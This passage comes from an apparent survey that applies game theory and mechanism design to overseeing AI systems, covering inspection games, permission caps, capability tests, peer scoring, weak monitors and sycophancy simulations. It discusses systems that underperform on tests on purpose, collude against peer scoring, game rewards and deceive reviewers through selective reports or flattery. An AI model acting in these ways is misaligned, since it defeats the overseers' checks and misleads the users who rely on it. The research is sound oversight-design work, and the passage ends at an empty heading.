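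Training reached the good equilibrium in a simulated grid. The designers trained an AI system to reach a goal and then placed lava on its usual route. The overseer could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so she replaced a dangerous step with a random safe one. The AI system and the overseer learned separately. The share of runs with violations fell from about 15% to zero, while the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%.

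In the second experiment, two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the AI system and the human. The tasks came from a benchmark in which an assistant with access to tools such as email or smart locks receives vague instructions. For example, a user asks it to place her first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but does not say what to buy or how much. The copies trained on 114 scenarios, and the researchers tested them on 30 others, with these averages over ten training runs:

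| Kind of step | System asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe | 3.9% | 2.7% |

This result shows that two language models can learn to coordinate without talking to each other. It is weak evidence about human overseers, who get tired and make mistakes. The designers had also decided which steps were risky. A question combined with oversight always prevented the harm, but a real overseer might look at a dangerous step and approve it.

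### A question that the human takes as a warning

Neither player in the Oversight Game has private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* keeps the same four moves, but in its version only the human knows what she values and only the AI system knows how good its proposal is. A contextual bandit is a repeated decision problem in which earlier actions do not affect later situations.

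In the paper's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The rack is sound with probability 0.7 and otherwise about to collapse. The robot's sensors detect which is true, but the operator cannot see this. For an operator who minds a collapse, the retrieval is worth 430 on average if the rack is sound and −840 if it is not. Another operator might want the item either way, and the robot considers the two kinds of operator equally likely. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, while overseeing does not reduce it.

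Suppose an operator who minds a collapse does not treat the robot's question as evidence about the rack. She values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot proceed. A robot that foresees this has no reason to give up 100 to ask. It therefore proceeds without asking and topples a rack it knows is unsafe, even though it shares her payoff and she could have stopped it.

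Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only about unsafe racks. She stops the retrieval whenever it asks. This gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 over never asking. Asking is worthwhile whenever the robot's probability that its operator minds a collapse is above 100/840, or about 0.12. This threshold does not depend on how rare unsafe racks are, because she learns from the question that this rack is unsafe. If she ignored that information, she would intervene only if more than about 34% of racks were unsafe.

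The intuitive criterion supports reading the robot's question as a warning, because a robot with a sound rack could only lose by asking. This reading fails if the robot asks about every rack, since the human's probability that a rack is unsafe then stays at 0.3 and she approves every retrieval. A coding agent that asks permission for every command could similarly train its user to approve dangerous ones. Such an agent should ask rarely, or say what it has found.

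Over repeated rounds, the operator may learn from accidents. With an unsafe rack, nine in ten retrievals end in a dropped item or a toppled stack, which never happens with a sound rack. The robot can also ask before she has learned to respond, accepting a lower payoff now so that she will intervene next time. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, asking early beats never asking when the probability that she minds a collapse is above about 0.13. The best mix of learning from accidents and asking early is still unknown.

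### The human's own reason to check

An AI system whose payoff differs from the human's may not warn her, so she has to decide when to check. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Suppose an AI system gains 1 from an undetected shortcut and loses 4 from one the human catches. Checking lowers her payoff by 1 but averts a loss of 10 if the system has taken a shortcut.

No predictable pattern is stable. If she never checked, the system would always take shortcuts, so she would start checking. If she always checked, it would take none, so she would stop. In equilibrium both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. If she checks with probability *k* and the system takes shortcuts with probability *s*, then

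(1 − *k*) × 1 = *k* × 4, so *k* = 0.2, and 10*s* = 1, so *s* = 0.1.

The human checks 20% of the time, and the system takes shortcuts 10% of the time. Her payoffs determine how often it takes shortcuts, while its payoffs determine how often she checks. So a harsher penalty for shortcuts reduces checking but leaves shortcuts as common as before, as with the penalties for false reports of "sound".

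| Change to the game | Checks | Shortcuts | Human's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| A caught shortcut costs the system 9 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| A check costs the human 0.5 | 20% | 5% | 0.5 |
| An undetected shortcut costs her 100 | 20% | 1% | 1 |

The human does much better if she can commit to a rate of checking. If she checks slightly more than 20% of the time, the system takes no shortcuts, and her average loss falls from 1 to about 0.2. Once she can commit, harsher penalties do help her, since with a penalty of 9 she needs to check only slightly more than 10% of the time. But because these checks find no shortcuts, she will be tempted to check less often.

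### Many users who rely on one another's work

The person who decides whether to check may not bear the whole loss. If she bore only 2 of the 10, she would gain from checking only if the system took shortcuts more than half the time. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers a whole population of users facing such choices. They range from those who work through the reasoning behind an AI system's answer to those who accept the answer with little scrutiny. Users change their habits according to how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes.

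Hila models the collective problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each user gains by skipping verification whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone skips it. The inspection game can produce this dilemma. Suppose 20 users depend on one another's work and share equally the loss of 10 from an undetected shortcut. Checking lowers a user's payoff by 1 but saves her only 0.5, so nobody checks and the AI systems take every shortcut.

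| What users do when the systems always take shortcuts | Loss to each user |
|---|---|
| Everyone checks | 1 |
| Nobody checks | 10 |
| One user alone skips checking | 0.5 for her |
| One user alone checks | 10.5 for her |

Hila argues that such a population can become locked into not checking the AI's work. Careful users fall behind colleagues who deliver faster, so they stop checking too. As more people delegate, undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the work. Hila also describes better outcomes, in which a minority of users keeps verifying or institutions impose audits, penalties and rules on disclosing how people used AI. Small teams may be able to agree on standards by talking.

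The argument is conceptual and includes no data, so it does not show how many users face a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who uses an AI system to prepare her own tax return bears much of the loss from an error, so she has a reason to check. When others bear the loss, an organisation could make each user liable for the full 10, which would bring shortcuts in the example back to 10%. It could instead require everyone to check slightly more than one task in five. That would end the shortcuts at a cost of about 0.2 per task, if someone enforces the requirement.

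## Designing rewards, permissions and tests for an AI system of unknown aims and abilities

An operator who cannot rely on an AI system's reports can instead let it act for her within limits. Economists call this delegation, and Bengt Holmström published an early analysis of it in 1984. In the earlier example, a job needs an amount ω of computing time, where ω is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the system wants to allot 0.1 more than the job needs. With cheap talk, the operator's expected loss is at best 0.031. If she lets the system choose the allotment, it always picks ω + 0.1, and her loss is 0.1² = 0.010.

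A cap helps a little more. Suppose the system may allot any amount up to *c*. The cap matters only when the system wants more than *c*, which happens when ω is between *c* − 0.1 and 1. It then allots exactly *c*. The best single allotment for those states is their midpoint, so

*c* = (*c* − 0.1 + 1)/2, which gives *c* = 0.9.

When ω is below 0.8, she still loses 0.01. Above 0.8, the allotment of 0.9 is within 0.1 of what the job needs, and her average loss is 0.0033. Her overall average loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0033, or about 0.0087. For any bias *b* up to one half, the best cap is 1 − *b* and her average loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

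| Bias | Cheap talk | System decides freely | System decides under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

The operator must not change the system's allotment afterwards. When the system allots 0.5, she can work out that the job needs 0.4, and she would like to cut the allotment. A system that expects the cut will ask for more, which returns them to the cheap-talk game, with a loss of at least 0.031. An overseer who corrects every decision can therefore do worse than one who sets a limit and accepts any decision within it.

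### Honest reports and obedient actions

A cap is a simple mechanism, a set of rules the designer commits to about what a system may report, what it may do and what rewards it gets. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies mechanisms for an AI system whose aims and abilities the designer does not know. The system first makes a report, which can be any behavior the designer can respond to, such as its performance on a test, its answers in an interview or its past work. The mechanism then sets a recommended plan and a schedule of rewards based on the report. Finally, the system learns more about the state and acts. A reward of minus infinity represents a prohibition, so the same framework covers both rewards and permissions.

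The framework relies on an AI system being able to deliberately write a worse program than it is capable of, but not a better one. A good program is therefore verifiable evidence of ability. Tests can't verify good aims in the same way, because a system with bad aims may be able to do everything that a well-meaning one does in a test.

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if every type of system does best by reporting honestly and then following the recommendation. Checking these two requirements separately is not enough. Suppose a developer supervises able systems closely and weak ones hardly at all, and an able system has these payoffs:

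| | Does the assigned work | Does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Shows its full ability** | 2 | 0 |
| **Pretends to be weak** | 1 | 3 |

The system gains by feigning weakness and then disobeying, although it would lose by doing only one of the two. The developer can prevent this by allowing any system that appears weak to take only the actions she would assign to a weak system.

The *revelation principle* simplifies the search for good mechanisms. If some combination of tests, interviews, permissions and rewards leads to a certain outcome in equilibrium, the designer can get the same outcome with a direct mechanism, which asks the system for its type and tells it what to do. Suppose one type would deliberately score 60% on a test and then take a particular action. The designer can instead ask for the type and, if the system reports that one, apply the rules that would have followed a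 score of 60%. Lying about its type would then have the same effect as copying another type's behaviour in the original scheme, which the system already had no reason to do. So if no direct mechanism works, a more elaborate test will not work either. Bergemann and colleagues prove this for one-sided imitation, but their result guarantees only that the good outcome is one of the equilibria, and there may be worse ones.

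### Tests that an able system can fail on purpose

Developers often test what a system can do and then decide what to let it do. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which language models deliberately scored badly after being told that a high score would lead developers to impose restrictions or remove the ability. They add that a system need not plan to behave this way. If developers retrain the systems they catch misbehaving, those that misbehave only when nobody is watching will remain.

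The earlier model of delegation with a cap can be extended to show when tests are useful. A system's ability is now the largest amount it can allot, and the designer knows how bias varies with ability. She sets the cap according to the test result. An able system can always get the cap meant for a weaker one by underperforming, so it will show its ability only if better results never lead to a tighter cap.

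Suppose half of all systems are weak and can allot at most 0.9, while the other half are able and can allot up to 1. One kind has no bias and the other has a bias of 0.5. If the designer could see each system's kind, she would leave the unbiased systems unrestricted and cap the biased ones at 0.5.

If the able systems are the unbiased ones, they show their ability on the test to get more freedom. The weak, biased systems would like the same freedom but can't pass. The designer's expected loss is then 0.042, the same as if she knew every system's type.

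If the able systems are the biased ones, the test does not reduce the designer's loss. They would fail it on purpose to escape the tight cap, so she can do no better than set one cap for all systems. A small increase in the common cap *c* changes her loss in proportion to the average squared bias minus (1 − *c*)². The best cap makes this difference zero. The average squared bias is 0.125, so (1 − *c*)² = 0.125, which gives *c* = 0.65 and a loss of 0.054.

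Bias might also be highest in moderately capable systems. In that case, the best policy sets the same cap for a range of these systems and loosens it for those that demonstrate greater ability.

The designer therefore needs to know whether the able systems are more or less biased than the others, which is a large part of what she wants to find out. If she gives the able systems complete freedom because she believes they are unbiased, but they are in fact the biased ones, her loss is 0.104, nearly twice what it would be with no test and a single cap.

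Many AI companies' safety policies require stronger safeguards for more capable systems. If the safeguards restrict what a system can do, such a policy gives a capable system a reason to underperform. The restrictions may still be right, but the developer needs a way to make underperformance harder. Bergemann and colleagues mention one such method, adding a little random noise to the system, which may expose hidden abilities.

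A system can also choose how far to underperform. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, considers a system that loses half the square of any shortfall between its ability and its score, but is less likely to be deployed if its score is high. Suppose the system values later payoffs as much as present ones, deployment is worth 0.5 to it, and each extra 0.1 on the test lowers its chance of deployment by four percentage points. It then scores 0.2 below its ability. If the developer looks at the score only half the time, the shortfall is 0.1, so the system distorts its score more when the developer relies more on the test. In the first case, a developer who knew the system's payoffs could add 0.2 to its score to recover its ability, but she could not tell apart systems with abilities below 0.2, because they would all score zero.

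### Lower bias or more predictable bias

Now suppose that all the systems are equally able and differ only in bias, so that any system can pass for any other. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if no bias is too large, the designer then gains nothing by offering different permissions for different reports. A single cap is best, and it satisfies

(1 − *c*)² = (average bias)² + variance of the bias.

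They use this to compare training methods. One method might lower the average bias but make the bias less predictable. They call a method more interpretable if it leaves the designer less uncertain about the bias, as measured by the variance. If a system can decide freely, the expected loss is the squared average bias plus the variance, so an equal reduction in either term lowers the loss by the same amount. This is no longer true under the best cap. In the table, systems with two possible biases are equally likely to have either.

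| Bias after training | Best cap | Loss if the system decides freely | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for certain | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 0.4 for certain | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.170 | 0.073 |

At an average bias of 0.2, removing the uncertainty lowers the loss under the cap by 0.004. At an average of 0.4, it raises the loss slightly, because the cap restrains the system if its bias turns out high and still lets it act usefully if its bias turns out low. This fits a result that Bergemann and colleagues prove, that improving either average alignment or predictability makes improving the other more valuable. A cap also makes some uncertainty tolerable. In one of their examples, a designer who can set a cap prefers a system with an average bias of 0.28 to one with 0.31, even though the first has nearly twice the standard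 deviation.

These results compare training methods that produce different ranges of bias. They do not cover learning the bias of a system one already has, so they do not show that understanding a system can do harm. Learning that bias never hurts a designer who can set the cap freely. If a researcher could tell whether a system in the last row had a bias of 0.3 or 0.5, the designer could set the cap to match, and her expected loss would fall from 0.073 to 0.069. The researcher would have to learn the bias from something other than what the system says about itself.

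### Scoring systems against each other

When a designer cannot check a report, she may be able to compare it with a report from another system. Suppose a code change is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and two AI systems inspect it. If it is sound, neither finds anything wrong. If it is flawed, exactly one finds the flaw, with each equally likely to do so. Both systems then vote, and each gains 1 by voting to approve. The human wants two approvals for a sound change and two rejections for a flawed one.

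A system that has found a flaw knows that the other has found nothing. A system that has found nothing thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other has found nothing either. The mechanism treats each report as a forecast of the other system's report, and rewards accuracy with the score

2 × (probability forecast for what the other reported) − (sum of the squared forecast probabilities).

On average, an honest forecast earns the highest score. If the other system is honest, the averages are:

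| What the system found | Reports honestly | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| A flaw | 1 | 7/9 |

The mechanism also deducts 1 for a vote to approve, which cancels the system's gain from approving, and allows only the recommended vote. Honesty is then better by 2/9 in either case, and the human gets the right votes every time without inspecting the code. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can get any feasible behaviour this way if there are finitely many types, each type has different beliefs about the others, and rewards can be as large as necessary. They also cite experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which peer scoring recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost when trained to deceive.

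The example also has a bad equilibrium. Suppose one system always reports a flaw and the other always reports nothing. The first scores 1 every time and would score 7/9 if it switched. The second scores 1/9 and would score −1 if it switched. Neither gains by switching, so they continue to reject every change and are right only half the time. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out such equilibria, and collusion generally, to later work.

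The designer must also know what each type believes about the others. If both systems tend to miss the same flaws, as similar language models may, scores that assume their mistakes are independent could reward the wrong reports.

Tian identifies a further problem when types vary continuously. A small lie of size *h* may gain the system an amount proportional to *h*, but it lowers a smooth peer score only in proportion to *h*². If the gain is *h* and the penalty is 10*h*², the system benefits from any lie smaller than 0.1. Making the penalty a hundred times larger reduces this threshold to 0.001, but no finite penalty deters every lie. The remaining lies may be harmless if rewards can be very large, but not if rewards are limited.

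### Rewards that depend on what another system does

A designer can also make each AI system's reward depend on what another system does. Suppose two systems each allot computing time to a copy of the same job. One wants to allot 0.1 more than the job needs and the other 0.1 less. Both know what the job needs, but the designer does not. She penalises each system by 4.5 times the squared difference between their allotments. In the only equilibrium, one allots 0.01 too much and the other 0.01 too little, so her total loss, the sum of the squared errors, falls from 0.02 to 0.0002.

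The penalty works because the two systems' biases are equal and opposite. If both systems wanted 0.1 too much, they would agree on the wrong amount and incur no penalty. If one wanted 0.2 too much and the other 0.1 too little, the allotments would be too large by 0.05 on average.

Bergemann and colleagues design more complicated rewards for opposed biases of unequal size. The human does not need to know either bias, but she must know exactly how one depends on the other. The difference between the two actions then reveals both biases, and the rewards correct for them. Strong enough rewards can bring the human's loss as close to zero as she likes. Bergemann and colleagues consider the case where the biases vary independently an open problem. A developer who trains one system to be the opponent of another would probably know that their biases differ in direction, but not by how much.

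### A weak monitor for a strong system

In another application in the same paper, a weaker AI system, the monitor, supervises a stronger one. The monitor can see the stronger system's bias, perhaps by reading that system's written reasoning, but it does not know the state and cannot do the job itself. Unlike the judge of a debate, it receives no arguments about the right answer. It may also have a bias of its own.

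Suppose the monitor wants to allot 0.1 too much, while the strong system has a bias of either 0 or 0.3. The human can give the monitor one of three powers. It may approve or reject the strong system, with a fixed allotment of 0.5 if it rejects. It may decide which allotments the strong system can choose from. Or it may set the strong system's rewards. The human's expected loss depends on how often the strong system is biased:

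| Chance that the strong system is biased | Monitor approves or rejects | Monitor sets permitted actions | Monitor sets rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 50% | 0.0450 | 0.0330 | 0.0100 |

A monitor that can only approve or reject will approve in both cases, so an unbiased system does exactly what the human wants. A monitor that sets permitted actions caps the biased system at 0.9, but it also stops the unbiased system from allotting less than 0.2, because the monitor wants larger allotments too. A monitor that controls rewards makes every strong system allot 0.1 too much. Giving the monitor more power therefore helps the human only if the strong system's bias is a bigger problem than the monitor's.

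Bergemann and colleagues show that the human can do better by restricting which rewards the monitor can choose. The monitor reports the strong system's bias, and the rewards exactly cancel the reported bias. The strong system can also choose either of two extreme allotments, such as 1.6 and −0.6, but the rewards make these attractive only if the monitor has misstated the bias. Suppose the monitor understates the bias by 0.1 to get larger allotments. The strong system then chooses 1.6 whenever the job needs more than 0.9, and the monitor's loss rises from 0.010 to 0.030. The monitor therefore tells the truth, and the human gets the ideal allotment. She needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

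But honest mistakes also trigger the threat. Suppose the monitor misjudges the strong system's bias by 0.05, too high or too low with equal probability, and reports its estimate. The strong system then takes an extreme action 5% of the time, and the human's loss is about 0.022. If the same monitor had set the rewards freely, her loss would have been 0.0125. A developer should therefore measure a monitor's accuracy before relying on a scheme that makes its errors so harmful.

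### Actions the designer has not thought of

These mechanisms assume that the designer can list every possible action, if only to prohibit the bad ones. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) drops that assumption. The principal knows some of the actions available to an agent, but others may exist, and she judges each contract by the worst result it could lead to. Under fairly general conditions, the best contract pays the agent a fixed share of the value it produces.

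Suppose a system receives a quarter of the value it produces and has a known action that produces 10 and costs the system 1. Its net payoff from that action is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. It will switch to an unknown action only if its payoff is at least as high, which requires the action to produce at least 6 on average. The principal therefore keeps at least 4.5 on average, whichever action the system takes. Replacing the share with a bonus of 2.5 for any result worth 5 or more gives a much weaker guarantee. The system might find a costless action that produces 5 slightly more than 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, which would leave the principal with about 1.5 on average.

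*Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that choosing at random between several such shares can give a better guarantee. If the developer loses nothing by giving rewards, as Bergemann and colleagues assume, a large share is better than a small one. In this example, a reward equal to the whole value guarantees that the system produces at least 9.

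This reasoning applies less well to a misaligned system because it assumes that an unknown action never benefits the agent directly. If sabotage were worth 2 to the system, it could produce nothing and still be better off than with the 1.5 it gets from the known action. The guarantee also requires the developer to measure the value correctly.

### Rewards that leave something out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that developers should expect their measures to be wrong. The paper compares a reward function to a contract. A *complete contingent contract* would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state, and would align the agent's incentives perfectly. Real contracts are almost never complete. For example, an agreement to deliver peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or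 the peas are rotten.

Most of the reasons that contracts are incomplete have counterparts in AI development. People can't foresee every situation, and working out more of them takes effort. Some things that matter can't be verified or, for an AI system, can't be turned into a reward with known techniques. Developers may also release a system intending to revise its rewards later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. They conclude that wrong rewards are routine and mostly unavoidable, so developers should design rewards with the gaps in mind.

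This argument also qualifies the assumption in assistance games that a system and its designer share a goal. Once a system pursues a stated reward that differs from what people want, it has a conflict of interest with its designer, even if it has no sophisticated plans.

Courts and customs fill many of the gaps in human contracts. A court may decide what the parties would have agreed about a hurricane their contract doesn't mention, and people usually know what others expect of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can use such norms in the same way. This could help a system that is trying to do what its developers meant, but a system with other aims might understand the norms and still ignore them.

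Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can depend only on what the evaluator can measure. A designer who measures both the action and the state exactly could get ideal behaviour, but rewards are useless if she can measure neither. Most of their applications assume that she observes the action exactly but not the state. This assumption fits an allotment of computing time or access to a particular tool better than it fits a long piece of code, because the designer can see every line of the code and still not know what it will do.

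### When incentives change or fail to work

These models also assume that the designer commits to her rules. In practice, developers revise their rules, and a system may anticipate the revisions. Tian's framework allows the system's aims and abilities to change over time and its present behaviour to affect its future permissions, but it still assumes that the designer commits at the start to how the rules will respond.

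In one of Tian's applications, the designer initially gives a system less autonomy than she would if she knew its type, and this gap shrinks over time. She restricts the system partly to collect larger payments from abler types. A developer who collects no payments from an AI system doesn't have this reason to restrict it, so the case for releasing AI systems in stages has to rest on something other than this result, such as the evidence gathered along the way.

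Even free rewards may have limited effects. In the computing-time example, a penalty of 0.2 per unit allotted exactly cancels a bias of 0.1. If the largest possible penalty is 0.1 per unit, half the bias remains. The designer must also know how much weight the system gives the penalty. If the weight is three times what she expects, the system will allot 0.2 too little and her loss will be 0.040, four times her loss with no penalty. If the weight is zero, her loss stays at 0.010.

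That last possibility is realistic, since Zhou and Ackerman found that language models did not work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make AI systems' choices more consistent, but a consistent system may still not respond to a new reward as the designer predicts.

A cap depends less on these assumptions, because software can enforce it whatever the system's aims. But the designer must still choose the right limit. If the system is biased to allot 0.1 too little, a cap of 0.9 has no effect, and she needs a minimum of 0.1 instead.

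## Influence that changes the listener's judgement or wishes

A cap on an AI system's actions does not limit what the system may say to the person who sets the cap. Most of the models so far assume that this person updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and that her wishes stay the same. If she updates wrongly, a message can shift her beliefs further than the evidence warrants. If her wishes can change, the AI system can alter the payoff it is meant to serve by influencing what she wants.

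### Informing, persuading, deceiving and manipulating

An AI system that gives a reviewer a complete test log informs her. If it picks the log most likely to win her approval, it is also trying to persuade her. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) separates kinds of influence by how they work. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that the listener uses in her own reasoning, deception gives her false premises, and coercion threatens her with penalties. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias.

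Ward and colleagues defined deception mathematically in 2023, using games drawn as causal diagrams. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a bluff. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees that choice decides whether to attack. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller gets 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, even when weak, and the opponent attacks only after a retreat.

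The definition has three parts:

- An agent *believes* a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the claim to be false.
- An agent *intends* an outcome if it would have been willing to follow some alternative policy had the outcome been certain anyway.
- A sender *deceives* a receiver about a claim if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the claim, and the sender does not believe it.

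A weak signaller that defends meets all the conditions for deception. The opponent holds back, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and the signaller would have retreated if it had been safe either way. The opponent has still reasoned correctly, because nine in ten signallers that defend are strong. By the same definition, the AI system that calls 3 in 7 unsound changes "sound" deceives the reviewer about every unsound change she approves, even if she knows the rule it follows.

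A true but selective report can also deceive in this sense. Suppose an unsound change passes one test and fails another, and the AI system shows only the pass. If the reviewer approves the change, she has acted on a false belief even though the log was genuine. Under a definition based on false premises, the same report might count only as persuasion. If the reviewer knows there were two tests and assumes the missing result was a failure, she rejects the change and the report has not deceived her.

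A failed bluff is not deception under Ward's definition, because the receiver never believes it, but an overseer would still want to know about the attempt. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures deception against a hypothetical listener who considers each stated fact very likely to be true. By this measure, a failed bluff counts as deceptive, but so does the exaggeration in Kartik's equilibrium, even though the real receiver corrects for it exactly.

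Flattery that the user asked for is harder to classify. Suppose a user asks an AI system to praise her poem, and it calls the poem brilliant. This is not deception if she only wanted cheering up and doesn't act on the claim, but it may be if the praise leads her to send the poem to a publisher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, which would exclude praise she knowingly requested, but it adds that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. The definition in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) does not require intent and depends on whether the human's behaviour benefits the system under its training objective, so it is easier to apply to a system that learned to flatter because users rewarded it.

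*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason includes some influence that is not manipulative and misses some that is. A fire alarm makes people leave without reflection but does not manipulate them, while carefully chosen facts can lead someone who reasons soundly to a false conclusion.

A precise definition can at least be used in training. Sahbane and colleagues tried two methods. The first removes the sender's influence on the receiver during training, so that the sender cannot learn to exploit it. The second starts from an honest policy and replaces it with a better one only if a check of every possible case finds no deception. Both methods stopped the bluffing. But in another game, where the sender could earn a reward only by telling the receiver something useful, the first method left the sender with nothing to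 learn. The second preserved honest communication, but checking every case is feasible only in very small games.

### When the listener updates wrongly

In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) still assume that the sender commits to a disclosure rule, but they let the receiver make mistakes when updating her belief. For many kinds of mistake, the belief she ends up with depends only on the prior and the correct posterior ν, and is written *D*(ν). The sender's best payoff is still found by stretching a string over a graph, but the graph is now of *v*(*D*(ν)) instead of *v*(ν).

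Suppose the reviewer in the code review is cautious and moves only halfway from her prior of 0.3 to the correct posterior, so that *D*(ν) = 0.15 + 0.5ν. After a "sound" report, her belief reaches one half, and she approves, only if the correct posterior is at least 0.7. The AI system can make such reports for 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of changes.

| How the reviewer updates | Correct posterior needed for approval | Changes approved | Her average score |
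|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a fifth of the way | None is high enough | 0% | 0.70 |
| Moves half way | 0.70 | 43% | 0.87 |
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 60% | 0.70 |
| Gives the prior odds half their weight | 0.40 | 76% | 0.54 |
| Ignores the prior | 0.30 | 100% | 0.30 |

A moderate reluctance to update helps the listener, because the AI system has to offer her better evidence. Neglecting her prior, however, hurts her. If she ignores it altogether, she treats sound and unsound changes as equally common, so a system that calls every change "sound" raises her belief that a change is sound from 0.3 to 0.5 without giving her any information.

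De Clippel and Zhang prove that, when *D* is invertible, no updating rule of this kind is easier to exploit than another under all payoffs. This includes comparisons with Bayes' rule, so training reviewers to follow Bayes' rule more closely would not always protect them.

Some mistakes don't fit this form, because the receiver's belief also depends on how the sender presents the evidence. One pass on the earlier test suite raises the probability that a change is sound from 0.3 to 0.68. A reviewer who hears about the same pass twice and counts it as two independent passes reaches 0.91. De Clippel and Zhang cite work by Levy, de Barreda and Razin in which a sender gets nearly everything it wants when the receiver treats correlated signals as independent.

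### Flattery and false certainty

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it tends to validate whatever its users say. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate a user who is trying to find out whether a claim is true. She starts by giving the claim a probability of 0.5. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. The chatbot sees two new pieces of evidence, each of which favours the truth with probability 3/5. With probability π it responds sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the opinion she just stated. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

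For each value of π, they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial reaches that certainty after twelve more misleading messages than accurate ones. If the chatbot may invent evidence, the share of these users who become that sure rises from almost zero when π is 0 to half when π is 1.

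The share is lower if the chatbot may report only true evidence, but it still rises with π. When the user states the falsehood, at least one of the two pieces supports it with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. When she states the truth, both pieces favour the falsehood with probability only 0.16. If the chatbot always flatters and her belief in the falsehood is *p*, the next message therefore supports the falsehood with probability

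0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*),

which is above one half once *p* exceeds 0.71. Beyond that point, true statements tend to push her further from the truth. If the chatbot flatters her in 60% of rounds, the tipping point is 0.85. Below about 42% there is none, and only a run of bad luck can mislead her. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of 50% to 70% for leading language models.

They also simulate a user who knows how the chatbot selects its replies and is unsure only of π. She becomes falsely certain much less often. If the chatbot may invent evidence, this still happens significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, but the rate falls at higher values because heavy flattery is easy to notice. Flattery by selecting truths is harder to notice, and with a truthful chatbot the rate stays above the impartial chatbot's whenever π is 0.2 or more.

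So a careful Bayesian can be led to false certainty, but Bayes' rule limits how often. If she starts at 0.5 and her model of the chatbot is right, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the values of π she considered possible. Otherwise, her 99% certainty would be wrong more than 1% of the time, which would violate the rule. The rate can be higher for a particular π, and even 1% would matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users. But the high rates in the simulations occur only when the user's model of the chatbot is wrong.

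*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reaches a similar result for a user who does not suspect flattery. Its chatbot invents examples that fit whatever hypothesis she proposes. Her chance of settling on any given hypothesis then equals the probability she gave it before the conversation, so she gains confidence without becoming more accurate. If she starts with a probability of 0.3 for a false hypothesis and the conversation goes on long enough, she has a 30% chance of ending up certain of it. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) replaces the ideal reasoner with a user who has biases and likes flattery. Her opinion can settle in either of two stable states, one of which is delusional.

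In these models, the chatbot's flattery is an assumption. Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026) instead derive misreporting from a commercial motive in *Sweet Little Lies*. Their emotional-support chatbot benefits from engagement and commits to a rule for telling users about their emotional state. Under its best rule, it tells the truth when a user needs support and sometimes misreports when she does not. This is much like the 3-in-7 rule in the code review.

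### Wishes that the AI system can change

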